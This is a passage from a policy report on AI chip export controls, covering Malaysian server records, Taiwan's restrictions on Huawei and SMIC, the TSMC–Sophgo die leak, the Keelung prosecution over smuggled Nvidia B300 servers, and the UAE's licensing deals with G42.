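Malaysia therefore seems not to know which servers are in its data centers more because it failed to collect records than because it needs American help. It has a stronger case for needing that help to trace who really owns the servers and where they were sold before they arrived. The US government may not have a complete list either, since it received no license applications for most sales to Malaysia before November 2026. BIS would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers for the missing records. The new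 license requirement should give it better records of future shipments.

A list from Washington would be most useful if Malaysia could compare it with its own records. If the American list showed 500 servers going to a data center that had reported only 400, inspectors would know to check that data center. Without a Malaysian register, the list would become outdated as soon as one local company sold a server to another.

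## Taiwan's export controls on Huawei and SMIC

Singapore and Malaysia have been looking for finished servers, but in Taiwan diversion can begin at the factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's leading foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it does not always know who will receive them. In October 2024 investigators found a TSMC-made chip inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company that TSMC had stopped supplying four years earlier. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's top chipmaker, to its own list of restricted entities. But in early December 2026 sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan.

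### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

A die is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit. A foundry prints many identical dies on a wafer and cuts them apart. The foundry or another company then packages one or more of them into a finished chip. Huawei's original Ascend 910 processor combined a computing die, a die for moving data in and out, four stacks of memory and two blank dies that only evened out the package, according to Tom's Hardware. The computing die does the AI calculations, and a company that obtains one can add the memory later.

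TSMC halted shipments to Huawei on September 15, 2020, to comply with new American rules, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. Many observers therefore assumed that SMIC was making Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910B. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* reported on October 22, 2024, that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart one of Huawei's best AI products and found a 910B made by TSMC. In a teardown, engineers open the package and examine the die, whose fine structure can show which factory's process produced it.

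The teardown could identify the chip's manufacturer, but TSMC had to identify the customer from its own order records. Sources told Reuters that Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company, had ordered chips matching the one in Huawei's product, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. TSMC said it had notified the governments in Taipei and Washington. *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that the company had told the American authorities by October 23.

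Sophgo quickly denied any connection with Huawei. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reports the denial alongside claims from unnamed industry sources that Huawei placed orders through companies like Sophgo. If the chips did match, the denial is hard to believe, because a foundry needs detailed design files to make a die, and Sophgo probably could not have supplied the files for a Huawei processor without Huawei's involvement.

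### How many dies were involved

A teardown covers only a few samples, so it can't show how many dies TSMC made. In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated the number at more than 2 million. Other analysts think Huawei stockpiled nearly 3 million through Sophgo, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

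These estimates count dies, and Huawei's newer Ascend 910C processor uses two TSMC dies, so 2 to 3 million dies would be enough for at most 1 to 1.5 million processors. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 1.2 million dies. At that rate, 3 million dies would last two and a half years, though Huawei had already used some of them and some were probably faulty.

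In October 2025 TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed a year earlier and that it had since halted production and sales, Notebookcheck reported. Huawei was still benefiting from the leak a year after it stopped, as one would expect if the company was working through its stockpile.

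### The American inquiry and the foundry rule

The US government opened an inquiry into TSMC's work for Sophgo. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of US$1 billion or more. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so the number of dies also affects the maximum TSMC could owe. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined US$1 billion, but BIS does not appear to have announced such a fine.

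BIS also changed the rules for foundries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the existing checks were too weak:

- BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit. But a chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limit.
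- A customer could order a die just below that count and have a packaging company build it into a more powerful product.
- Some contracts prevented the foundry from examining the customer's design files, and it is hard to judge performance from those files anyway.

Foundries therefore depended on what the customer told them about the chip. BIS wrote that the risk of a designer lying "is not hypothetical".

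The new rule, published on January 16, 2025, reversed the starting assumption. A foundry needs a license to ship certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer, the designer qualifies under criteria in the rule, or an approved packaging company vouches for the chip's technical details. BIS preferred to rely on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which production process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

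That month BIS also added 16 organizations to the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, including Sophgo. The foundry rule probably does more to prevent a repeat, because if Huawei replaced Sophgo with another little-known designer, that designer would still have to satisfy one of the three conditions. In November 2026 BIS published further license requirements for chips whose designers are based in China or five other countries.

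Because TSMC's factories use American technology, the foundry rule bound the company without Taiwan's government having to do anything.

### Taiwan's listing of June 10, 2025

Taiwan had already told BIS in public comments in May 2025 that it would extend its export controls on semiconductors and try to "prevent the outflow of national critical technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*.

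On June 10, 2025, the International Trade Administration, part of Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, added 601 names to its list of restricted entities for strategic high-tech commodities. They included Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries, along with organizations in Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar. The additions brought the list to 10,844 names, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). The ministry did not announce the change at first. Reporters found it on the agency's website that Saturday, Taipei Times reported, and the ministry issued a statement the next day.

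Sources disagree on which goods need a permit. Nusca (2025) wrote in *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* that companies need approval to ship "anything" to a listed entity, while MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) limits the requirement to controlled items. The difference matters for AI chips because Taiwan had not yet added them as a category to its list of controlled commodities. The official wording quoted by Export Compliance Daily supports the broader reading, since it requires companies to get a permit before exporting to listed entities without limiting the requirement to particular goods.

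An exporter's duties are set out in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023). For a sale to Huawei, they work like this:

1. The exporter checks the buyer's name against the list.
2. It applies to the International Trade Administration for a permit, attaching the sales documents and an assurance about the end use. The assurance can come from the importing country's government or from the buyer itself.
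3. If the goods originally came from a country that must approve their re-export, the exporter attaches that approval as well. For many American goods, this would be a BIS license.
4. Customs releases the shipment only if there is a permit.
5. The exporter keeps its records for five years and must hand them over if officials ask where the goods went.

The listing cut off little existing trade. Taiwanese technology companies expected little effect because they had already pulled back from the two firms, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). Huawei and SMIC had been on the US Entity List for years, and TSMC could not lawfully make advanced chips for Huawei without a US license. The listing mattered more for goods outside US jurisdiction, such as materials and equipment that Taiwanese suppliers make without American technology. It also gave Taiwan's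 customs service its own reason to stop a shipment.

### Why the penalty for chips is so small

Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019), the penalty for exporting strategic high-tech commodities without a permit depends on the destination. Exporting them to a "restricted region" is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$92,500), or both. For any other destination, the exporter faces an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a suspension of trading for up to a year, or the loss of its trading registration.

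China is a restricted region only for 12 types of chipmaking equipment. Under this law, a Taiwanese company commits a crime if it secretly sends an etching machine to SMIC, but not if it sends AI chips to Huawei. The gap seems to date from 2012, when China was a restricted region like Iran and North Korea. The ministry proposed lifting that status except for chipmaking machines, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). The exception made sense if the worry was that China would build its own advanced factories, and its drafters had little reason to consider China buying finished AI processors.

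The maximum fine is less than a quarter of the average value of the servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026. A fine that size would hardly affect a large manufacturer, though a suspension of exports could cost it a great deal. Neither penalty would do much to deter a smuggler with a disposable company. To seek a prison sentence over AI chips, prosecutors have to charge another offense, such as the document falsification alleged in the 2026 case over Nvidia B300 servers.

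### Why the list would not have caught Sophgo

Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC too late to affect the Sophgo orders, but an earlier listing probably would not have stopped them. Customs officers compare the names on a shipment's papers with those on the list. The papers for these orders would have named Sophgo, which was on neither country's list when TSMC was making the dies.

The Foreign Trade Act also requires exporters to declare the true end user. TSMC could have named Sophgo as the end user in good faith, relying on Sophgo's written assurance. If Sophgo then passed the dies to Huawei, it would have broken that assurance in China, where Taiwanese investigators have no authority.

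The name check matters even more for some trusted exporters. Companies with an approved compliance program may not need a permit to ship goods to the United States or Japan if they have checked that the buyer is not on the list. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork on trade with friendly countries, but an unlisted intermediary in one of them could avoid official review altogether.

The American foundry rule is better suited to this problem because an order to TSMC for a powerful die draws scrutiny whoever placed it. Taiwan could not copy that approach just by adding names to its list. In July 2026 the legal bureau of Taiwan's legislature recommended a system of checks before a deal is concluded, to stop goods from reaching a forbidden buyer through a third country, according to 台灣大紀元's *防堵第三地轉運 法制局籲建交易前管理制度*.

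The list also omits some companies that the United States has already identified. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank urged the government to review organizations that the United States had listed before 2022, but advised against adopting every U.S. listing automatically.

### Plans to make chip exports a crime

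The ministry updated the entity list again on June 9, 2026, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026). At the same time, it responded to a Bloomberg report that Taiwan was considering much broader controls. The report, published in Taipei Times as *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), said officials might limit AI chip sales to every customer in China, with a threshold based on processing power.

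A week later the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said his ministry had begun amending the relevant laws but had to consult the national security, science and finance authorities (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026). In October he confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list and that unauthorized shipments to China would become a crime, but he gave no starting date (自由時報, *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責*, 2026).

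Legislators wanted to go further. At a public hearing on November 2, they discussed a new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act (許, 2026, *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*). The table compares the existing law with the ministry's plans and the legislators' proposal.

| | Law in early December 2026 | Planned or proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that China can't receive without risk of prosecution for the exporter | 12 types of chipmaking equipment | Ministry: add AI servers and advanced chips. Legislators: also add key wafer materials and parts |
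| Chinese buyers subject to special restrictions on AI chips | Listed entities | Under consideration: all buyers in China |
| Maximum prison term | Five years, but not for chips sent to China | Ministry: apply the five-year maximum to chips. Legislators: raise it |
| Shipments through a third country | Exporter must declare the true end user | Legislators: add a specific ban on circumvention |
| Illegal profits | Confiscation not mandatory | Legislators: make confiscation mandatory |

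Lin Chin-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued at the hearing that the ministry did not need a new article to expand the list. He appears to be right, because Article 13 of the existing act lets the ministry announce which goods and regions it controls. The ministry could therefore make unauthorized chip exports to China a crime by publishing a notice. It would need the legislature only for changes such as longer prison terms and mandatory confiscation.

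The delay therefore looks more like a political choice than a legal problem. Taiwan and the United States were still working out the details in June, and a threshold that differed from the American one would create new confusion for exporters. In November the ministry was planning to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). It was still drafting the controls in early December (蕃新聞, 2026, *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估*).

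### American pressure or protection of Taiwan's industry

China's foreign ministry responded to the 2025 listing by accusing Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". The timing gives some support to the claim that Taiwan acted to please the US. Taiwan had promised BIS stronger controls only weeks earlier, and its president, Lai Ching-te, had pledged that year to address American concerns about exports. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said the new names came mainly from the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Most of the 601 entities had no obvious connection to Taiwan's chip industry.

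Taiwan also had its own reasons to restrict Huawei and SMIC. SMIC competes with TSMC, and Huawei was trying to build a Chinese supply chain that did not depend on Taiwan. Nusca notes that several Taiwanese companies had reportedly helped Huawei build chip plants in China. In 2023, well before the listing, Taiwan named 22 core technologies to protect, including advanced chipmaking processes, and set prison terms of five to 12 years for passing related trade secrets to China, according to Taipei Times (2023).

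Taiwan has also enforced those rules against people working for companies from friendly countries. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. Prosecutors had earlier raided the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking secrets to Intel, an American company, which suggests that Taiwan is not acting only to please Washington.

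Protecting Taiwan's industry is a good explanation for listing SMIC and Huawei, but a poor one for the controls Taiwan has planned since. Nvidia's servers contain American chip designs, and a Chinese buyer learns little about TSMC's manufacturing by running them. The controls would also deprive Taiwan's server makers of potential customers. Officials may believe that AI chips strengthen the Chinese military forces that threaten the island, which would be reason enough to restrict them, but Kung said the planned controls would correspond to American measures because of commitments Taiwan had made in its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. Under that deal, Washington cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% in exchange for investment and other concessions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

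## Taiwan's prosecution over Nvidia B300 servers

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that a group of traders, brokers and suppliers' employees bought 130 servers from Supermicro by pretending they were for a data center in Taiwan, then got 74 to customers in China. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The accused include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

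Sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors based their case on how the defendants had obtained the servers.

### Eight defendants or nine

Prosecutors charged eight people over the exports and a ninth only in a related case about money taken from a distributor, according to their announcement, which is summarized in 三村 (2026), *台湾、AIサーバー不正輸出事件でNVIDIA・Supermicroの関係者含む9人起訴*. This is why news reports differed on whether eight or nine people had been charged. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists the surnames of all nine.

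| Defendant | Position | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Manager, Nvidia's Taiwan office | Told Nvidia that the required checks were complete and asked it to approve the order |
| Lin | Sales manager, Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Handled the order |
| Wang | Sales manager, Supermicro's Taiwan branch | Hinted to Lin that he knew about the sales to China, and was promised a share of the proceeds |
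| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron, a Supermicro distributor | Introduced a Chinese buyer |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger Technology, which bought the servers | Planned the resale and gave Supermicro a false statement |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Put forward another Chinese buyer |
| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom, the data center company | Helped conceal that the site could not support 130 servers |
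| Yu | Head of Chance See International, a customs clearance company | Took part in the exports |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | Issued false invoices to hide some of the proceeds (related case only) |

A tenth suspect, also surnamed Chen, ran Flying Tiger. He was still at large in August, and prosecutors had not indicted him.

### Breach of trust and forgery

The eight export defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, a person who manages someone else's affairs commits breach of trust by violating that duty for unlawful gain and causing harm. An employee who helps a customer get around the company's checks fits that description. The traders and brokers owed no such duty to Nvidia or Supermicro, so prosecutors are presumably treating them as accomplices. The forgery charges concern false documents about who would use the servers and where.

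These charges treat the suppliers as the victims, so prosecutors have to show that the scheme harmed them. That could be difficult because Supermicro was presumably paid for the servers it delivered. The prosecutors' statement, which Taipei Times quotes, accuses the defendants of "increasing corporate compliance costs" and damaging Taiwan's international image. Only the compliance costs are a harm to the suppliers, and a defense lawyer could argue that they are too indirect.

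A case under Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act would put more pressure on suppliers than the Keelung charges, which are based on the premise that Nvidia and Supermicro had sound rules and that their employees betrayed them. In one Foreign Trade Act case, Taiwan's High Court ruled on appeals involving GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte. The company itself was a defendant, and the court described its duty to train staff in export controls and check that they followed the rules.

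American prosecutors can charge the export itself. In a separate case against Supermicro's co-founder, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges a conspiracy to break American export control laws with servers assembled in the United States. One of the accused in that case is also named Chang, but he is not the Nvidia manager.

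The Keelung prosecutors asked for the five-year maximum sentence for Chang and three others. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that they called Chang the "key figure" in releasing the chips and said he had shown a poor attitude since. They requested leniency for Ho and Lu, who had confessed and cooperated, according to 王's *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (2026).

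TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* reports that prosecutors sought sentences of up to six years. That figure may include the related case, in which Ho, Lin and Lu are accused of taking about NT$39 million (US$1.2 million) from Albatron, a Taiwanese company. They are charged with aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act, which carries three to ten years in prison. This is the heaviest possible sentence in the whole affair, although the group earned far more from the exports to China than the three allegedly took from Albatron.

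### Where the 130 servers went

Prosecutors say the two Chens got Flying Tiger onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers in February 2025. Around the same time, they gained control of a company in Japan they could use as a stopping point. They found a customer and planned the exports that July. When the customer could not pay, Lu put them in touch with a Chinese buyer. Supermicro delivered the servers in three batches.

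| Delivery to Flying Tiger | Servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First and second lots | 2 + 64 = 66 | 50 reached China through Indonesia and 16 went there directly |
| Third lot | 64 | 8 reached China through Japan and Hong Kong; 56 stayed in Taiwan |

Taiwan therefore stopped 56 of 130 servers, or 43%, all of them among the last 64.

The 43% doesn't measure how much smuggling Taiwan catches overall, because it covers a single order that investigators happened to uncover. If other groups had sent 1,000 servers to China unnoticed, the share stopped would fall to 56 out of 1,130, or about 5%. Nobody knows how many servers were actually sent unnoticed. Known cases also overrepresent interrupted shipments, because an interruption is one way investigators discover a scheme.

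According to 三村, prosecutors say two central figures made US$21,205,531 from the 74 servers after deducting what they had paid for them, while Focus Taiwan attributes the money to the fugitive Chen alone. That is about US$287,000 per server, more than three times the highest administrative fine Taiwan can impose for exporting controlled goods without a permit.

The price the group paid for the servers is less certain. The blog post *涉走私輝達GB300至中港澳 美超微、青雲、是方電訊遭檢方搜索* (彌勒熊, 2026) puts the cost of 50 seized servers at NT$700 million, or about US$440,000 each. The post gives a lower count than the indictment and a different chip model, but its price is close to the average for the servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026. If the group paid that price, it resold the servers at a markup of about 65%.

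It also means the 56 servers held in Taiwan cost about US$25 million, more than the alleged profit on all the others. If the state keeps them, the Chinese customers may bear the loss rather than Flying Tiger, because prosecutors say the payments came from a Chinese company.

### How the on-site check failed

To prevent this kind of resale, Nvidia and Supermicro required a buyer to be on Nvidia's approved list, provide documents about the end user and intended use, and keep the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site. 王 gives the threshold as eight or more, but an order of 130 required an inspection either way.

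A site visit should have been a good test of whether Chief Telecom's facility could run the servers. A server with eight B300 chips draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 servers would need about 1.8 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a technician could have asked how much power the site had available. Prosecutors say the facility had too little electricity and bandwidth, and that the defendants knew this and hid it. According to the indictment, Chang nonetheless emailed senior people at Nvidia, saying the check was complete and asking them to approve the order. Supermicro then agreed to the sale.

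If that is right, the main weakness was that Nvidia relied on one manager's word. Head office might have caught the problem by asking for the site's power contract or calling the data center independently. It also seems unwise to give sales staff a central role in an inspection that could lose them a sale.

The companies had other chances to notice. Prosecutors say Chang concealed that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that its money came from China, which a review of the payments might have revealed. Because the deliveries were staggered, Supermicro could also easily have sent someone to count the 66 servers that were supposed to be running at Chief Telecom before it released the third lot. The indictment says Supermicro released the second lot after receiving a false statement from the two Chens, so it seems to have asked for assurances when it needed to inspect the servers.

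Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro described the two accused as former employees and said its cooperation led to their arrests. Prosecutors had already searched its Taiwan office by then, so its cooperation did not start the investigation, but it may have helped them identify the two men. 蕃新聞 reports that Supermicro said it was not a target and that an internal review had cleared its current senior officers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier criticized Supermicro's compliance program, but prosecutors say the person who vouched for the check worked for Nvidia.

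In September, the Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined the company NT$1 million (about US$31,000) for serious weaknesses in its sales and purchasing controls, according to 三立新聞網. The fine is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars in sales that the distributor's chief executive allegedly helped to arrange.

### Why 56 servers stayed in Taiwan

Customs officers noticed something wrong with the last shipment, which was bound for a company in Japan. They asked for an export permit for strategic high-tech commodities, and the case came to light before a permit was issued. Taiwan had not yet added AI servers as a category to its control list, so it is unclear which part of the list customs relied on.

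The permit rule was useful here despite its small penalty, because customs could hold the shipment until it had a permit. An application would also have given officials reason to look closely at the Japanese company.

Luck may also have played a part. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026) reports that the case grew out of a coast guard drug investigation. The customs query could have delayed the servers long enough for the coast guard to reach them, but the order of events is unclear. On May 20, 2026, officers searched 12 locations, and the coast guard photographed Supermicro servers in a Keelung warehouse.

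Prosecutors said the next day that they wanted to detain three people. *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (Taipei Times, 2026) called the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On June 29, prosecutors searched Supermicro's Asia-Pacific headquarters near Taipei, along with Albatron and Chief Telecom, and questioned six more people (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*). By late July, seven people were in custody, including the Nvidia manager.

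### The advantage of acting at the source

Manufacturers build many AI servers in Taiwan, so its customs service can stop a server before it has passed through several countries and owners. Customs had another advantage in the Keelung case because Supermicro had sold the servers for use in Taiwan. An attempt to export them contradicted the sales documents, and investigators could find both those and the export papers in Taiwan.

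Authorities in later transit countries rarely find such a clear contradiction. Malaysian customs officers who see a crate in transit, for example, have no record of what the first buyer promised the manufacturer. The Keelung prosecutors only had to show that the servers were not going to be used at a data center in Taiwan, which they could visit.

Most of the people the prosecutors wanted to question were also in Taiwan. A Taiwanese search warrant could cover the suppliers' local offices, the distributor, the data center company and the customs broker. Prosecutors searched Supermicro's office 40 days after the first raids, while Singapore's police spent more than a year seeking American help with the company.

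Acting early also covers more routes. The group shipped servers through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong as well as directly to China, which suggests that closing one route would not have stopped it. But every server had to leave Taiwan, so Taiwan's customs service had a chance to stop them all.

It missed most of those chances. The 16 servers that went directly to China are the most troubling, because there was no third country to disguise the destination. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) says the group forged customs paperwork to export servers. Officers who check only the paperwork can miss a server as easily at the port nearest the factory as anywhere else.

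The advantage would also shrink if smugglers named a data center in Malaysia as the end user from the start. The exports would then match the sales documents, and Taiwanese officials would need someone in Malaysia to check the site. They could do much more themselves about servers sold for use in Taiwan. If manufacturers reported those servers' serial numbers to customs, officers could compare them with servers found in outgoing shipments, without waiting for a lead from a drug case.

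## The UAE's safeguards in return for chips

Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan started looking for servers after someone had bought them, but buyers in the UAE first needed a US license. American officials could therefore withhold chips until the buyer met their terms, and they used this power mainly on G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers and accepted security and reporting conditions, and it has held talks about selling itself to American owners. In return, it has won permission to buy more and more chips, but the current one expires on April 6, 2027.

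### Why Washington worried about G42

G42 develops AI, builds data centers and rents out computing power. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes it as by far the largest player in the UAE's data center market, with one unit, Khazna, that runs the buildings and another, Core42, that runs the chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A promise from G42 is therefore close to a promise from the state, but G42 would also be well placed to help China if the state wanted to do so.

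In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies were investigating G42. Officials feared it could pass American technology to Chinese companies or the Chinese government, according to a summary by The Decoder. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had raised G42's work with Huawei and others when Sheikh Tahnoon visited.

A more specific allegation emerged in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, as Middle East Eye recounts. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank critical of the transfer, identifies the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The allegation rests on anonymous sources, and it is unclear whether G42 knew how China would use the technology or whether anyone broke a law. If true,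 it helps explain why Washington was slow to license chips, but it does not show that G42 broke its promises, which it made later.

American officials also had wider reasons for caution. Dubai had been a route for goods going to Iran, and China is the UAE's largest trading partner. In February 2025 a source told Reuters that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

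### What G42 gave up before Microsoft invested

G42 announced in December 2023 that it would cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides (Confino 2023, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*). Under American pressure, G42 began removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. It also moved workloads onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

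Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

The two companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it is a contract between two private companies, which they drew up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

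- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, which establish who a customer is before it gets access

TNW adds that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. The arrangement was unusual because Microsoft was also an investor in G42 and, according to SemiAnalysis, its biggest customer, so it stood to lose money if it found a serious breach and had to pull out. But Microsoft needed export licenses for its own data centers in the UAE, and it could have lost them by concealing a breach.

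The separation from China applied to G42, not the whole country. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business were still operating in the UAE in May 2025. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged American officials to ask what the UAE government was doing about the country's other technology companies.

### The agreement of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI agreement and plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

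The governments issued summaries of the agreement, but its best-known number comes from press reports. Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, and Reuters' sources gave the same annual figure. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned greater access to chips.

The official terms below come from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) and the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

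| Subject | Official terms | Press and analysts' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No number given | 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies |
| Operation | G42 builds the campus; American companies operate the data centers | OpenAI and Oracle run the first gigawatt |
| Customers | Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers, with tighter customer checks | Nothing more specific |
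| Investment | The UAE invests in, builds or finances US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own | Nothing more specific |
| Security | The UAE aligns its national security rules more closely with American ones and prevents diversion | A month later, US officials had not settled the conditions or how to enforce them |

The investment term supports the UAE's earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. It addresses an American worry that cheap energy and state money would draw AI data centers abroad, but does nothing to stop diversion.

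MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* describes reports from that June that officials had not yet decided on the security conditions. If the reports were accurate, the presidents had announced the campus before their governments agreed on how to protect it. Washington could take this risk only because the announcement did not release any chips, and BIS still had to issue the licenses.

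G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. The companies planned to switch on the first 200 megawatts in 2026. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, reported that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the machines, which fits the official promise of American operators. But if G42 keeps a fifth of the chips for its own cloud business, as SemiAnalysis reported, it is less clear who will run those.

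### Licenses for Microsoft and then G42

Months after Trump's visit, the Commerce Department had not issued licenses under the new framework, and Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE. "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," Microsoft president Brad Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. The delay shows how much pressure a license requirement can put on a buyer, in this case an American company.

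| Date | Buyer | What the US approved | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft | The equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | The equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s | "Updated and stringent technology safeguards" |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | The equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
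| July 10, 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Purchases without a license, with no limit on numbers | Approved end users only; approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 |

Microsoft's licenses look large beside G42's because Microsoft counted them in A100s, a chip from 2020. A GB300 is at least several times as powerful as an A100, so the 60,400 "equivalents" were probably fewer than 10,000 actual chips. G42's approval was therefore much larger. Reuters put the value of 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion.

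Microsoft said it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029. About two-thirds of this is for data centers, and the total includes its stake in G42. Microsoft stressed that it was spending this money in the UAE, not raising it there.

G42 waited longer than Microsoft for its approval, which came in November 2025. In October, after the first approvals reportedly left G42 out, a spokesperson said the company had the protocols to house and own advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). BIS thus licensed a company it could easily punish at home before it licensed an Emirati one.

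### What the security conditions require

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not explain the security and reporting requirements for G42. It says only that BIS was discussing them with the company and would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". Mohammed Soliman, who supports the deal, called this a "vague mandate" in the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) and asked the department to publish standards for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries.

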